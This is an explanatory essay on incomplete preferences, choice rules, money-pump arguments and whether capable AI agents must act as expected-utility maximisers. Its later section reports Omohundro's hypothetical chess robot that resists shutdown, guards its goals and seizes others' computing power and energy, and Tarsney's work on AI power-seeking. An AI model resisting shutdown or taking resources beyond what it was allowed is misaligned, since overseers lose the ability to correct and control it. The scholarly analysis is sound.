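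Uncertain probabilities can leave options unranked even when the utilities are precise. A graduate who knows exactly how good a musical career would be, but puts the chance of success anywhere between 10% and 40%, may be unable to rank it against law. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) represents such agents with sets of probabilities or sets of probability-utility pairs. It also gives reasons for using a set that don't involve incommensurable values, such as when an adviser knows only some of a client's preferences or acts for several people who disagree.

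### Choosing from what is left

The usual rule for a total ordering, which economists call optimality, is to choose an option that is at least as preferred as every other. This rule is too strict for the graduate because neither law nor music is at least as preferred as the other, so the graduate could choose neither.

Maximality permits any option that no alternative beats. The graduate may take either job if the options are A and B. If A+ is also offered, the graduate may no longer take A, because A+ beats it, but may still take B.

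A stricter rule permits an option only if it is the best under at least one admissible utility function. In the graduate's case, the admissible functions are the weighted averages of the two scores with both weights above zero. Both weights must be above zero because, with all the weight on the first score, a job scoring 8 and 2 would tie with one scoring 8 and 3, although the graduate prefers the second job. A fifth job, D, teaching music at a school, shows how the rules differ. It scores 5 and 4.

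| Rule | Jobs permitted from A, A+, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| Optimality | None |
| Maximality | A+, B, D |
| Best under some admissible function | A+, B |

Nothing on the list beats teaching, but it doesn't come first under any weighting of the two scores. The same is true of the balanced policy that can't be found with weighted sums. A coin toss between A+ and B averages 5.75 on the first score and 4.75 on the second, which is better than teaching on both, so at least one of A+ and B outscores teaching whatever the weights.

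*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) shows that the two rules permit exactly the same choices if the agent can also choose any lottery over the listed options, and every function in a suitably well-behaved set respects all the agent's strict preferences. The graduate could then choose the coin toss, and maximality would reject teaching too. Without lotteries on the list, the stricter rule seems too strict. A graduate who can take only one job and dislikes the gamble's extremes has a sensible reason to teach, and the rule forbids it only by comparison with an average that nobody can have. But someone who accepts independence can't give that reason, because their utilities should already include any dislike of extremes. They could object only that the coin toss isn't on offer.

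Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes another rule, strong maximality. The agent removes every option that an available alternative beats. It then removes any option that ties with a removed one, and repeats this step until no more options can be removed. If preferences are transitive, strong maximality permits the same choices as maximality, so the new rule matters only to someone who agrees with Bradley that an agent with gaps in its preferences can rationally violate transitivity.

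Bradley's example is a teacher who gives three students a range of marks in each subject because the exact marks are uncertain.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann beats Bob because she is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked, although transitivity would require Ann to rank above Carol. If only one of the three can win a prize, maximality permits Ann or Carol, since nobody beats either of them. Strong maximality permits only Ann, because Carol ties with Bob and Ann beats Bob.

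The example is less convincing because Bob and Carol don't tie. If Carol got one more mark in maths, the teacher's verdict would stay the same, since each student would still be better at one subject. By the dollar test, that makes it a gap rather than a tie. With a gap, the teacher's preferences are transitive, and strong maximality permits Carol as well. There may be better examples, but this one gives little reason to abandon transitivity.

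Bradley replaces transitivity with a weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. So even on Bradley's view, the sugar drinker with the preference cycle is irrational. For a finite list of options, strong maximality always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if preferences meet this condition.

### Hare's two boxes

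Gaps in a preference ordering cause a different problem when the agent doesn't know which option it is choosing. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) considers people who have no preference between A and B, even when one of them is slightly improved. Suppose someone puts a contract for the law job in one closed box and a contract for the music job in another, using a fair coin to decide which goes where. They then add a small pay rise to whichever contract is in the right-hand box.

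| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B |
| Right | B+ | A+ |

The right-hand box offers the same chances of law and music as the left-hand one, with a rise added, so it seems the obvious choice. Yet the graduate doesn't prefer its contents whichever way the coin landed, having no preference for B+ over A if it was heads, or for A+ over B if it was tails.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes this as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. For instance, a coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails beats one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, although the second pays more if the coin lands tails. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if it is certain not to prefer the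 first gamble's result to the second's. The principles agree when the outcomes are amounts of money, but they can't both be right about the boxes when the agent's preferences have gaps.

The right-hand box does better on both of the graduate's scores. If the rise also takes music to 3.5 and 7.5, the left-hand box averages 5.5 and 4.5, and the right-hand box averages 6 and 5. Any agent with a multi-utility representation must follow Stochastic Dominance here, because every function in the set gives the right-hand box at least as much expected utility as the left-hand box, and at least one gives it more.

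Francis and Gustafsson argue that we can't always defer to the opinion we would have if fully informed. They are replying to a possible defence of Statewise Maximality, which says that the graduate won't prefer the right-hand box after opening the boxes, and so may defer to that opinion now. Suppose one ticket gives law with a rise on heads and law without it on tails, and another ticket does the reverse. The graduate will certainly prefer one ticket to the other after the toss, but should still be indifferent between them before it.

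A better defence, which Francis and Gustafsson credit to Miriam Schoenfield, is that we care about gambles only because we care about their results. On this view, the graduate has no reason to prefer the right-hand box if it can't produce a result the graduate prefers. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the graduate cares about pay and fulfilment, and about overall rankings only because of them. The boxes offer equal chances of the more fulfilling job, so neither is better for fulfilment. Suppose law pays $50,000 more than music and the rise is $1. On heads, the left-hand box pays $49,999 more, and on tails the right-hand box pays $50,001 more, so the right-hand box is better for pay, by $1 on average.

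An agent can sensibly prefer one option to a gamble without preferring it to any of the gamble's possible results. For example, suppose one job offer pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday, and the alternative is a coin toss between a job paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. Someone may be unable to rank the first offer against either job in the coin toss. But the coin toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first offer to the coin toss.

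Their direct argument for the right-hand box adds a third box, which contains B on heads and A on tails. The right-hand box is better than the third box however the coin lands, because it contains the same job with a rise. If the graduate doesn't care which job goes with heads, the third box ties with the left-hand box. By transitivity, the graduate must prefer the right-hand box to the left-hand one.

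But should the graduate be indifferent about which job goes with heads? To show this, Francis and Gustafsson bring in an option that is worse than both in every respect, such as C, the data-entry job. When one job is worse in every respect, nobody has trouble comparing the two, so ordinary reasoning about chances should apply. A coin toss that gives A on heads and C on tails is then exactly as good as one that gives C on heads and A on tails, and the same goes for B and C. Now consider four gambles with three equally likely results:

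| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping C with A or with B. The remaining result is the same in both gambles, so by Savage's sure-thing principle it makes no difference, and neighbouring gambles tie. By transitivity, gambles 1 and 4 tie. Both give C on result 3, so that result can be ignored too, which leaves a coin toss between A and B in gamble 1 and the same toss with the jobs swapped in gamble 4. So the graduate must be indifferent about which side of the coin gives which job.

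The argument is strong against anyone who accepts transitivity and the sure-thing principle. A defender of Statewise Maximality can reject the sure-thing principle, as people with Allais's preferences do, and some philosophers would rather weaken independence than prefer a gamble whose results they don't prefer. But they would then lose the multi-utility theorem too, which is a lot to give up just to be allowed to take the box without the rise.

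### What gaps cost an agent

The most obvious drawback of a partial ordering is that it gives less guidance, and the problem grows quickly with the number of functions. Suppose each of k functions independently had an equal chance of ranking either of two options higher. They would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1/2 for two functions but only about 0.2% for ten. Real functions agree far more often, since most ways of scoring jobs give some weight to pay, but an agent with many unrelated goals could find that almost no option on its list beats another.

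Something other than preference then has to decide between the options that remain. As Bradley points out, preferences explain why an agent rejected some options but usually not why it took one of the others. Preferences explain why the graduate rejected data entry, but habit or the order of the advertisements may explain why the graduate chose law over music. Evren mentions a model in which the choice depends on a decoy. Adding a law job with a slightly lower salary, which is worse than A but not worse than B, makes the agent more likely to choose A. A series of arbitrary choices may also leave the agent with an outcome it would never have chosen.

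An agent with a partial ordering also has more to compute if it wants to find every option it may choose. Finding the highest of 100 numbers takes 99 comparisons, while checking each pair of 100 options under two functions could take 9,900. Evren warns that some preferences take infinitely many functions to represent even when there are only a few outcomes, which makes the problem like finding every efficient compromise between infinitely many people. But Aryal shows that with a finite list of options, a finite number of linear inequalities describes all the utility functions that fit the preferences, so standard linear programming software can search them.

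If the agent needs only one acceptable option, it can avoid most of this work by maximising an Aumann utility, which always picks an option that no other option on the list beats. This suggests the objection that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is an equally capable and usually simpler agent with complete ones. For example, a graduate who maximises the sum of the two scores never takes a job that the original graduate would have to reject, and needs no extra rule for unranked jobs.

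The objection is right about any single choice, but the two graduates can behave differently over several. The one who maximises the sum always takes law with a rise over music, and would give up a small part of the rise to do so. The original graduate has no such preference, and might take law over music on Monday and music over law with a rise on Tuesday. These choices look intransitive, like those of the worker who couldn't rank coffee against a walk, so no utility function that puts law with a rise above plain law can describe them. A reply in the discussion of the forum post *Why Not Subagents* similarly argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a sensible rule for trading without being representable as a utility maximiser.

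Whether the simpler agent is an improvement depends on why the graduate hadn't ranked the two jobs. If the graduate just hadn't got round to comparing them, picking weights saves time and does little harm. But an adviser who doesn't know how the graduate trades pay against fulfilment would do better to say that law and music are both acceptable, and ask. Maximising the sum gives the two scores equal weight, which the graduate never agreed to.

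## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, but only if it ignores what it turned down earlier. If it takes its earlier choices into account, it can avoid the loss without ever choosing something it likes less. It is harder to say whether taking them into account is rational, and whether the agent's preferences remain incomplete over a long series of choices.

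### A loss that nothing forces

Ruth Chang described the simplest case in 1997. Suppose the graduate who can't rank law against music already has a contract for the law job. A recruiter offers to swap it for the music job, and will then offer to swap back for a $20 fee. The graduate knows about both offers in advance.

The graduate has no preference between law and music, so they might accept the first offer. The fee is too small to give them a preference, so they might accept the second offer too. They would then have paid $20 for the contract they started with.

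The graduate's preferences don't favour accepting either offer, though. If the graduate tosses a coin each time, the recruiter collects the fee in one case out of four. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this a non-forcing money pump and notes that it is a poor business plan. If the graduate accepts the first offer and refuses the second, the recruiter has only exchanged one job for another. In the dean's Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the candidate's preferences required them to pay.

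### Trying to force it

Gustafsson thinks a rational graduate would refuse the first offer. Accepting both would mean knowingly paying for something they could have had for free, so at least one acceptance must be a mistake. It must be the first, because by the second offer the free law contract is gone and the graduate is choosing between two jobs they can't rank. The first acceptance is also the one the graduate would regret. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so accepting the first offer is irrational even for a graduate who then keeps the music job.

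This leads to a rule of precaution, which forbids giving up an option when doing so could lead to something worse but not to anything better. The rule protects the graduate from the recruiter's two offers but makes a new money pump possible. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the graduate again starts with the law contract, and accepting any offer ends the negotiation.

| Offer | If the graduate accepts | If the graduate refuses |
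|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law minus $20 | The recruiter makes offer 2 |
| 2 | Law minus $40 | The recruiter makes offer 3 |
| 3 | Music | The recruiter makes offer 4 |
| 4 | Music minus $20 | Law, free |

The graduate works backwards from the last offer:

- **Fourth offer.** They can't rank law against music minus $20, so they might take either.
- **Third offer.** Refusing might lead to music minus $20, which is worse than music, and can't lead to anything they prefer to music. Precaution tells them to accept.
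- **Second offer.** They are in effect choosing between law minus $40 and music. They can't rank these, so they might take either.
- **First offer.** Refusing might lead to law minus $40, which is worse than law minus $20, and can't lead to anything they prefer to law minus $20. Precaution tells them to accept.

The graduate pays $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing all four offers, and this time every step that matters is compulsory.

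Most of the argument's assumptions also appear in the case against cycles, including separability, the principle that only the options still available matter. It also uses Gustafsson's earlier assumption that a gap can survive a small loss on either side. The rule of precaution rests on three further assumptions:

- accepting both of the recruiter's original offers is irrational;
- if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice;
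- what an agent actually does later doesn't affect whether its present choice is rational.

An obvious objection is that if the graduate knows they always settle such cases in a way that would make them keep the music job, they have nothing to guard against. Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the graduate expects. But Gustafsson concedes that a similar objection would work if it were irrational for the graduate to depart from their usual way of settling such cases. The second acceptance would then be the mistake, and the first could be fine. This objection contradicts separability, so the argument depends heavily on that principle.

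### Why the other axioms need this one

Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Because the graduate prefers law to data entry, independence requires them to prefer a coin toss between law and music to one between data entry and music. If their preferences are complete, they can violate this only by preferring the second coin toss or by being indifferent. A small fee or bonus turns indifference into a preference that an exploiter can use. If their preferences can have gaps, they may have no ranking of the two coin tosses, and a small fee may not create one.

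Transitivity has the same problem. An agent might like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but not rank A against C, even as equals. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out by appealing to completeness, then uses money pumps against the remaining violations. Even given completeness, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

Gustafsson's argument against preference cycles doesn't need completeness, because the Upfront Money Pump uses only strict preferences. It is therefore still a good argument if the argument for completeness fails, but ruling out cycles requires much less of an agent than expected utility theory does.

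### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. Thornley's agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. A graduate who follows this rule and swaps law for music will then refuse to pay $20 to switch back, because they have already turned down law without the fee.

An agent that follows this policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z. At least one of Y and Z must be no worse than X, because otherwise the agent would have foreseen this and taken X.

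The policy never makes the agent act against a preference. To do so, it would have to forbid Y, because Y is worse than X, and leave the agent with Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z. But X would then be better than Z too, because preferences are transitive. Both later options would be worse than X, which contradicts the previous step. The same reasoning works with more than two later options, since anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden.

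The policy conflicts with separability. By the time the recruiter makes the second offer, the graduate can no longer have the free law contract, so Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost. Only the graduate's preference between the remaining options should guide the choice.

I think this objection is weaker here than it is for cyclic preferences, where sticking to a plan means turning down something the agent now prefers. Considering sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to do the same, as with the bad but expensive meal. The graduate has no preference between music and law minus $20, so something else has to settle the choice. They could toss a coin, but using their memory of earlier choices avoids the risk of losing $20.

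The objection is stronger if the question is whether the graduate is rational. Suppose Thornley's policy is only a habit, and the graduate could rationally break it. Then accepting the second offer wouldn't be a mistake, so by Gustafsson's argument accepting the first would be a mistake, even if the graduate never breaks the habit. A defender of gaps can reply that taking law minus $20 would be irrational even though the graduate doesn't prefer music to it. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends incomplete preferences using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, and suggests that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. If the question is only whether the graduate loses money, a reliable habit is enough to prevent the loss.

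### Choosing between whole plans

Remembering past options doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose the graduate holds the law contract and can swap it for music, and then swap music for law with a pay rise. If they accept only offers they prefer to what they have, they keep the original contract and miss the pay rise. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley proposes a broader policy called the Caprice Rule. The agent compares the outcomes of every available series of trades, rejects any outcome worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. Under this rule, the graduate rejects the original contract because law with a pay rise is available.

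The rule also protects the graduate from the Precaution Money Pump. Of the five possible results, law minus $20 and law minus $40 are worse than law, and music minus $20 is worse than music. That leaves law and music, and the graduate can get either without paying.

Sami Petersen turned this approach into a general theory in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The theory builds on Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which rejects options that are worse than an available alternative, and any options that tie with those. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to the plans the agent can still carry out. From the plans that pass, it removes any that is worse than a plan that was available earlier. This second step chooses only among plans that the agent's current preferences permit, so it never makes the agent act against them.

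Petersen separates two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a loss, and opportunistic if it never even stumbles into a sure loss or misses a sure gain. The results depend on how the agent plans:

| How the agent chooses | Result | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time, by strong maximality | Unexploitable, but not opportunistic | No chance events |
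| Making a new plan at each step, by Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | No chance events, or events whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's later plans |
| Backward induction, by Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | Also when those probabilities do depend on its later plans |

These results all hold even if preferences violate transitivity, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. When chance is involved, the agent must also value a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes, and its preferences between plans must not change as it acts. Under these conditions, a plan that is permissible at the start stays permissible as the agent carries it out, and no impermissible plan becomes permissible.

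Petersen and Gustafsson both allow backward induction, but they treat the agent's later choices differently. Gustafsson's graduate doesn't know whether they will keep the music job, so they guard against the worse possibility. Petersen's agent treats "take music and keep it" and "take music and swap back" as separate plans, then rejects the second because keeping law would be better. Petersen's approach seems more natural, at least for an agent that reliably carries out its plans. But Petersen's theorems show only that such an agent avoids losses, and don't address Gustafsson's claim that it is irrational to let past options matter.

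### Two friends and a pizza

A different argument, by John Wentworth and David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents*, is that an agent with gaps would do better by committing itself to fill them. They imagine sharing a pizza and give each topping these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

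John and David share a pizza and get a few random opportunities to swap it for another, and either of them can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, because John likes it least and David likes it most. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

John and David could both gain from a contract. Suppose that over 100 dinners, the last offer of the evening is to replace mushroom with anchovy 10 times and anchovy with pepperoni 30 times. John agrees never to veto the first swap, and David agrees to allow the second a third of the time, chosen at random. They then gain and lose 10 anchovy pizzas, so overall they exchange 10 mushroom pizzas for 10 pepperoni. John loses 10 points on the first kind of swap and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10, so each ends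 up 10 points better off.

The contract also makes the pair act like an agent with a single utility function. If David's utilities are weighted 2/3 and John's 1/3, mushroom scores 4/3, and anchovy and pepperoni both score 7/3. An agent maximising this score would always swap mushroom for anchovy and would be indifferent to swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no three options fit this pattern, the agent's preference gaps behave like ties, and a utility function already describes its choices. They mention several weaknesses in the argument. For example, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no such contract that attracts them both.

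Thornley replies that the pair lose out because of the veto, not because of the gaps in their preferences. Under the Caprice Rule, if they know they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they won't stay with mushroom. If they don't know that pepperoni will follow, they may miss it, but that gives them no reason to change their preferences, just as someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket has no reason to change theirs.

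Wentworth objects that an agent can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades it will get. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain series of trades as a lottery. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and taking anchovy gives them a probability q of a later chance to get pepperoni, which they would accept. Taking anchovy is then worth 1 + 2q to John and 3 − q to David, while mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David. If q is more than 1/2, both gain, so under the Caprice Rule they take anchovy without any contract.

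Thornley also argues that commitments help even a short-sighted agent only when some offers are likelier than others. Suppose that half the time, choosing music would lead to an offer of law with a rise, and half the time, choosing law would lead to an offer of music with a rise. A graduate who can't look ahead and chooses law with probability p misses a rise with probability

1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2,

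whatever p is. Committing to one career doesn't help. If the first situation occurs 60% of the time instead, always choosing music cuts the chance of missing a rise to 40%.

These replies show that an agent can avoid the missed gains without first filling the gaps in its preferences, but it may still end up acting as if its preferences were complete. If John and David applied the Caprice Rule to all 100 dinners at once, they would reject the veto policy, because the contract's policy is better for both. They might well adopt the contract's policy, and then the weighted score would describe their choices.

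### Do the gaps close over time?

Suppose the graduate will spend six months in each of two jobs. They choose first between law and music with a rise, then between law with a rise and music. Adding up the two scores from their earlier comparison of jobs gives these totals:

| First job | Second job | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Law with a rise | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Law | Music | 11 | 9 |
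| Music with a rise | Law with a rise | 12 | 10 |
| Music with a rise | Music | 6.5 | 14.5 |

The second plan is worse than the third on both scores, and the other three plans are permissible. If the graduate starts with music, they can choose either job next. But if they start with law, they must continue with law, even though they still have no preference between the two second jobs considered separately.

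Petersen uses "the trammelling concern" for the worry that an agent's choices will keep restricting its later ones until it acts as if its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that if the agent knows its possible plans in advance, the gaps in its preferences remain, because several plans were permissible at the start and it was free to pick any of them. Similarly, a mule that can't compare hay with water doesn't come to prefer water by walking towards it, even though its behaviour is now predictable.

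In the discussion below the post, Wentworth objects that this only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start. The agent picks a plan, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and for some purposes what it actually does matters more than what it was free to do. Petersen answers that we still can't use those preferences to predict its next decision. An agent that picks music over law with a pay rise may pick the law option when it faces the same choice again.

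Both points seem right, but they apply to different situations. Within a single plan, one utility function may describe everything the agent does, as it does for John and David. The agent can choose differently when it faces a separate problem. An agent that plans more of its future at once will face fewer separate problems.

Unforeseen options are harder to deal with. Suppose the graduate chooses music over law, and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers law minus $20. The graduate refuses because they have already turned down law without the fee. If they had never been offered law without the fee, they could have accepted. Their earlier choice in effect makes them act as if they preferred music to law minus $20, although they have no preference between the two.

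Petersen proves that no gaps close in this way if the surprise adds new routes but no new outcomes, and that there is a limit to how many can close even when it adds new outcomes. Suppose an agent ranks jobs by salary within each of five careers but cannot rank jobs from different careers. However many surprises it meets, it can still choose any of the five careers' best-paid jobs whenever they are on offer.

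That limit doesn't cover the graduate, because it applies only when options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups. The graduate ranks data entry below both law and music, so all three would have to be in one group, but law and music can't share a group because they're unranked. Another of Petersen's results does cover agents like the graduate. Under it, the agent can still choose between unranked options if there is no possible option it prefers to any of them. If salaries can always go higher, no job meets that condition.

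These results also leave out surprises followed by chance events. Petersen suspects that including them wouldn't change much, but hasn't proved it.

Closing a gap in an agent's preferences adds a strict preference where there was none, so it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Thornley makes this point in the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, a 2023 forum post. But the agent may have no reason to keep its gaps open. Wentworth notes that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent never prefers its original preferences to the completed ones, and Thornley accepts that this is still a problem.

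## Must a capable AI agent behave like an expected-utility maximiser?

No theorem shows that a capable AI agent must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Training and competition probably make agents less wasteful, which brings some of them closer to behaving like one. But even if we know that an agent maximises some utility function, we can't predict much about what it will do unless we also know what kinds of things it values.

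### From money pumps to predictions

Some AI safety researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their coherence argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't behave as if maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan would have given it more of something it values and no less of anything else.
2. Capable AI agents won't follow dominated plans.
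3. So capable AI agents will behave as if maximising expected utility.

Gustafsson uses money pumps to assess whether an agent is rational, but the coherence argument is a prediction about how a capable agent will behave. That prediction fails if the agent avoids losses without maximising expected utility, even if it does so through a habit that Gustafsson would call irrational.

The argument goes back to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems that improve themselves will come to resemble the rational agents of von Neumann's economics. In a talk that year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro admitted that a machine with a complicated history might not obey a list of axioms, but argued that breaking them would make it waste time, energy or other resources.

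Omohundro's example of such a cost is a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes a habit like this only where shiny bumpers are common. A self-improving AI could look for its own weaknesses before anything exploited them, so Omohundro expected it to become much more consistent than any animal.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) also describes "drives" that advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract them. Suppose a robot values only winning chess games, as in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. It will protect its utility function, because a robot with different goals would win fewer games. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, even if they belong to others. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adds revenge to its goals to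 deter attackers, even though taking revenge uses up resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what an agent would probably do if its utility function were random. He finds that power is useful for most utility functions. But no suitable measure of power ranks every pair of options, so we often can't predict an agent's choice without knowing more about its goals. We can predict its choice better when it has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts in a footnote that the coherence argument justifies this assumption.

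### Budgets and fruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, gave the argument its most popular form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Besides the usual preference cycle, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved |
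|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 |
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 |

If Robert pays for the transplant but not the dialysis machine, he could buy the machine instead, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. Once no such swap would help, his choices fit a single price per life. He has taken the options that cost less than this per life, apart from any too large for his remaining budget, and refused those that cost more. Robert may never have thought of a price, and he doesn't care about money for its own sake.

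A second example doesn't need a common goal like saving lives. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. According to Yudkowsky, if no consistent exchange rate fits Alice's trades, some other set of trades would have left her with more fruit of every kind.

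This example assumes less than the money pumps do, because Alice only has to prefer more of each fruit to less and doesn't need a view on how apples compare with oranges. But the exchange rate applies only to the trades she makes as part of one plan. If she has preferential gaps, she could use a different rate in a separate problem.

### Does the theorem exist?

In 2023 Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite supports the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated plan. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems establish which preferences a utility function can represent, but not that an agent with other preferences will lose anything. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but these arguments are about beliefs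 rather than preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin but can pay $1 to guess how it will land, and receives $3 if it guesses correctly.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | +$2 | −$1 |
| Guess tails | −$1 | +$2 |
| Don't play | $0 | $0 |
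| Guess at random | +$0.50 on average | +$0.50 on average |

Not playing is dominated, because guessing at random does better on average whichever way the coin lands. Guessing heads isn't dominated, and an expected-utility maximiser would guess heads if it thought heads more likely than tails. The theorem generalises this. If an agent can also choose policies at random, under suitable conditions a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances.

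So the theorem can recover probabilities from an agent's behaviour, but the table already contained a number for each result. If the prizes were a law job and a music job that the agent couldn't rank, we wouldn't know what numbers to write. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. He finds a similar mistake in Omohundro's 2007 paper, which assumes that preferences without cycles must form a total ordering. The graduate's preferences have no cycles, but they don't form a total ordering because the graduate can't rank law against music.

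Yudkowsky replied that completeness is easy to add. An agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can use the swap as one step in a money pump. But an agent that takes account of what it has turned down, as Thornley's does, avoids the loss. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it harmless to leave out the assumption that preferences are complete and transitive, but the omission matters because Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences.

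Wentworth complains more generally that critics concentrate on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem when other results are more relevant. Those results derive utilities or probabilities from the assumption that an agent gets as much as it can of several things at once, such as money and energy. This is a fair reply to someone who has considered only von Neumann and Morgenstern, but Thornley also discusses the complete class theorem. Wentworth concedes that none of the classic theorems starts from the assumption that an agent is powerful. They start from other properties, which a powerful agent might not have. For instance, an agent that produces enormous amounts of energy could be powerful even if it wastes most of that energy.

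### The twitching robot

In 2018, Shah made a different objection, that the conclusion of the coherence argument is empty even if it is true. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches at random. We can define a utility function that gives 1 point for each movement the robot actually makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other. The robot maximises this function perfectly. We can define such a function for any behaviour, so learning that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

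Choices that look cyclic can come from consistent preferences that depend on time. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

The twitching robot also has none of Omohundro's drives. A robot with the goal of twitching as often as possible might collect spare parts and resist being switched off, but this one does neither. Shah thinks people probably will build AI systems that pursue goals. The evidence for that has to come from facts about how people build AI, because the theorems don't imply it.

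The usual reply restricts what the utility function can be about. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth imagines an agent that holds a number from 0 to 99, can change it in certain ways on each of ten turns, and cares only about the final number. For example, from 23 it can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. The value of holding 23 now must then equal the highest of those four numbers' values on the next turn. This condition, a Bellman equation, holds whichever final numbers the agent wants, so an observer can test for it without knowing the agent's goal.

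An agent with a preference cycle fails the test, though it could still be maximising a function over whole histories or over rewards at each step. Wentworth concludes that coherence is a real constraint only on long-term planning. Similarly, any system is efficient by some made-up measure, but few use money or energy efficiently.

This is a good answer to the claim that coherence can never predict anything, but it adds the premise that the agent cares mainly about how things turn out. Training makes that fairly plausible, since developers often reward agents for working code or correct answers, and going round in circles lowers the score. But an agent can also care about how it acts, like the person described in a comment on Wentworth's post who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honour throughout.

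Suppose some pupils in a classroom stock market don't care about their play money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They will pass up easy profits. If some of the other pupils want to make money, the first group will soon run out of it and leave the market to those who trade sensibly, but this doesn't give the first group any reason to change what they want.

### Where would a pressure come from?

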